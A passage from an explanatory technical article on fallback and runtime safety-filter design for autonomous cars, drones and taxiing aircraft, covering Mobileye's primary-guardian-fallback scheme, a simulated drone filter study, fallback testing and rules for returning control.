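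The method has three weaknesses. It requires data on how the fallback would have performed in the same situations. For human drivers, this data is hard to get, and their performance may change as they get out of practice. The method can also stop the agent from improving. When d is 1, the agent's own loss is multiplied by zero, so it learns nothing about how to act from the examples it hands over. Finally, the network can only defer in response to something in its inputs. If a shared fault makes the camera and radar both read 8 m too long, the inputs look ordinary and d stays near zero.

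### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

Voting can't always settle what to do. Mobileye gives the example of three systems, where one proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight on. No proposal has a majority, and averaging them could give a worse result than any one of them.

The company's alternative has three parts. The primary proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane or a path for the car. The guardian checks whether that answer is valid. The fallback produces its own answer. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it, and the fallback's otherwise. The guardian only has to classify an answer as valid or invalid, even when the primary has thousands of possible answers to choose from, so the scheme works where a vote would not. Checking a path for collisions is also often easier than planning one.

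Mobileye states that if each part fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others, the whole scheme fails with a probability proportional to ε². The reason is that a wrong answer requires at least two failures:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

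Each of these has a probability of about ε², so the total is about 3ε². With ε = 0.001, that is three failures in a million. If 5% of each part's failures have a shared cause, the total rises to about 53 in a million. Both figures are the same as for a majority vote among three sensors. A guardian trained on the same road images as the primary could easily accept the primary's mistakes.

### A filter that shows a drone the worst case

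A cautious fallback can keep the learned policy in use. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, compared two ways of protecting simulated delivery drones when satellite navigation is unreliable. About 65 drones per episode followed crossing and merging routes. Once a second, each drone's policy chose to slow down, hold speed or speed up to keep the drone at least 100 m from every other drone. The policy had been trained only on accurate positions.

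The degradation level R runs from 0 to 1. At level 1, an adversary can shift a drone's reported position by up to 60 m along each axis and its reported speed by up to 2 m per second, choosing the errors that best hide danger. Both limits are proportional to R.

Both filters start by working out the most dangerous situation that fits the reports. The designer assumes a maximum level of degradation, and the software shifts the reported positions of each pair of drones towards each other by the largest error possible at that level. With an assumed maximum of 0.7, two drones on the same line that appear to be 200 m apart could each be 42 m closer, so the worst case is a separation of 116 m.

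The filters then differ in how they use this worst case.

- The observation filter gives the worst case to the policy as its input and lets the policy choose the action.
- The action filter lets the policy act on the original reports, then checks the chosen action against a safety formula based on the worst-case distance and closing speed. If the action fails the check, the filter substitutes the nearest action that passes.

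The action filter made almost no difference. The table shows near misses per episode (two drones passing within 100 m of each other) with the observation filter and without any filter, over 100 episodes at each level.

| Degradation level | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the levels tested, the observation filter cut near misses by 90% and increased the average minimum separation from 250 m to 375 m. Zongo and Wei think it did better than the action filter because the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, while the safety formula covers only the next step. Overriding a single action can interrupt a manoeuvre that was going well. When the formula gave closing speed a very large weight, the action filter did worse than no filter at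 all.

The equivalent in case two would be to give the car's policy the radar's reading of 42 m and let it decide how to brake. This works only if the policy responds well when the true distance is 42 m. The action filter still has one advantage, because its check provides a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, which a regulator may insist on.

When navigation was healthy, the filter raised near misses from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode (first row of the table). That is only about two against eight in 100 episodes, so part of the increase could be chance, but a more pessimistic setting also made healthy flights worse. If these figures are accurate, a filter that is always on prevents 0.30 near misses per episode at level 0.5 and causes 0.06 when nothing is wrong. It therefore reduces near misses overall only if navigation is degraded to that level in more than about one episode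 in six. Where degradation is rarer, the drone should switch the filter on only when it has some sign of trouble, such as a weak satellite signal.

Zongo and Wei did all of this in simulation and assumed that each drone's heading was correct. They warn that an adversary who could falsify headings might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing. The filter also slows the drones more than necessary, but Zongo and Wei did not measure by how much.

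### What a fallback has to satisfy

A fallback must not depend on the source the agent has stopped trusting. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a driving system with a main perception path made of learned models and a separate fallback path without them. The fallback protects against mistakes common to learned models, but not against a dirty lens if both paths use the same camera. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes handing control to a "verified and trusted" module as soon as a detector reports a fault, but even a verified module will brake too late if its distance reading is 12 m too long.

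*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) tested two fallbacks that meet this condition. A neural network steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway using camera images, and a second component detects when the network is likely to fail. One fallback ignores the images and steers with a short formula based on satellite position and heading. The other slows the aircraft, which requires no extra sensor. In the examples shown, slowing down kept the aircraft on the runway where the network alone would have steered it off.

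The fallback must also be ready in time. In the taxiing system, the detector and fallback lengthened each control cycle from 30 to 40 milliseconds, a small delay at taxiing speed. But in case two, a fallback controller that needs half a second to start would be too late for an obstacle at 42 m.

A fallback is ready only if it works, which is easy to neglect because fallbacks are rarely used. Suppose a car's backup controller breaks on average once every 1,000 hours of driving, and a garage tests it once a year, after 500 hours of driving. On a random day, there is about a 21% chance that it is already broken. If the car tests it before every one-hour trip, the chance falls to about 0.05%. At power-up and after every landing, the 737 MAX's redesigned flight computers test the switches that let one computer cut off the other's commands to the stabiliser.

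A fallback can work and still handle the rest of a trip badly. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several driving architectures in simulated tests where the main system made mistakes. One design switched to its fallback planner whenever it predicted a collision, and could not continue the trip. The switches also made the ride much less comfortable. Another design restricted the car's movements but had no second planner, so it could not find a way around a pedestrian walking in its lane. A fallback that can only stop is enough for safety on a quiet street, but if it takes over often, passengers will need one that can keep driving.

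Finally, the fallback needs a stated rule for returning control. The original MCAS rule was bad because the system took control back five seconds after the pilots released their switch, even though the vane was still wrong. The redesigned version stays off for the rest of the flight. That is a good rule for a function the aircraft rarely needs, but a car needs its camera too often to disable it until the next service whenever there is brief glare.

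A car could instead wait for a run of good readings before returning control. If the gap between its camera and radar readings has a constant 5 m bias, a single check still falls within the 3-sigma limit 78% of the time, so a car that returned control after one good check would switch back almost at once and soon switch away again. If it waits for 100 good checks in a row, which takes ten seconds, a 5 m bias has practically no chance of passing, while healthy sensors pass at the first attempt about 76% of the time. A 2 m bias would still pass in about 17% of attempts, and two sensors with the same error would pass as easily as healthy ones.
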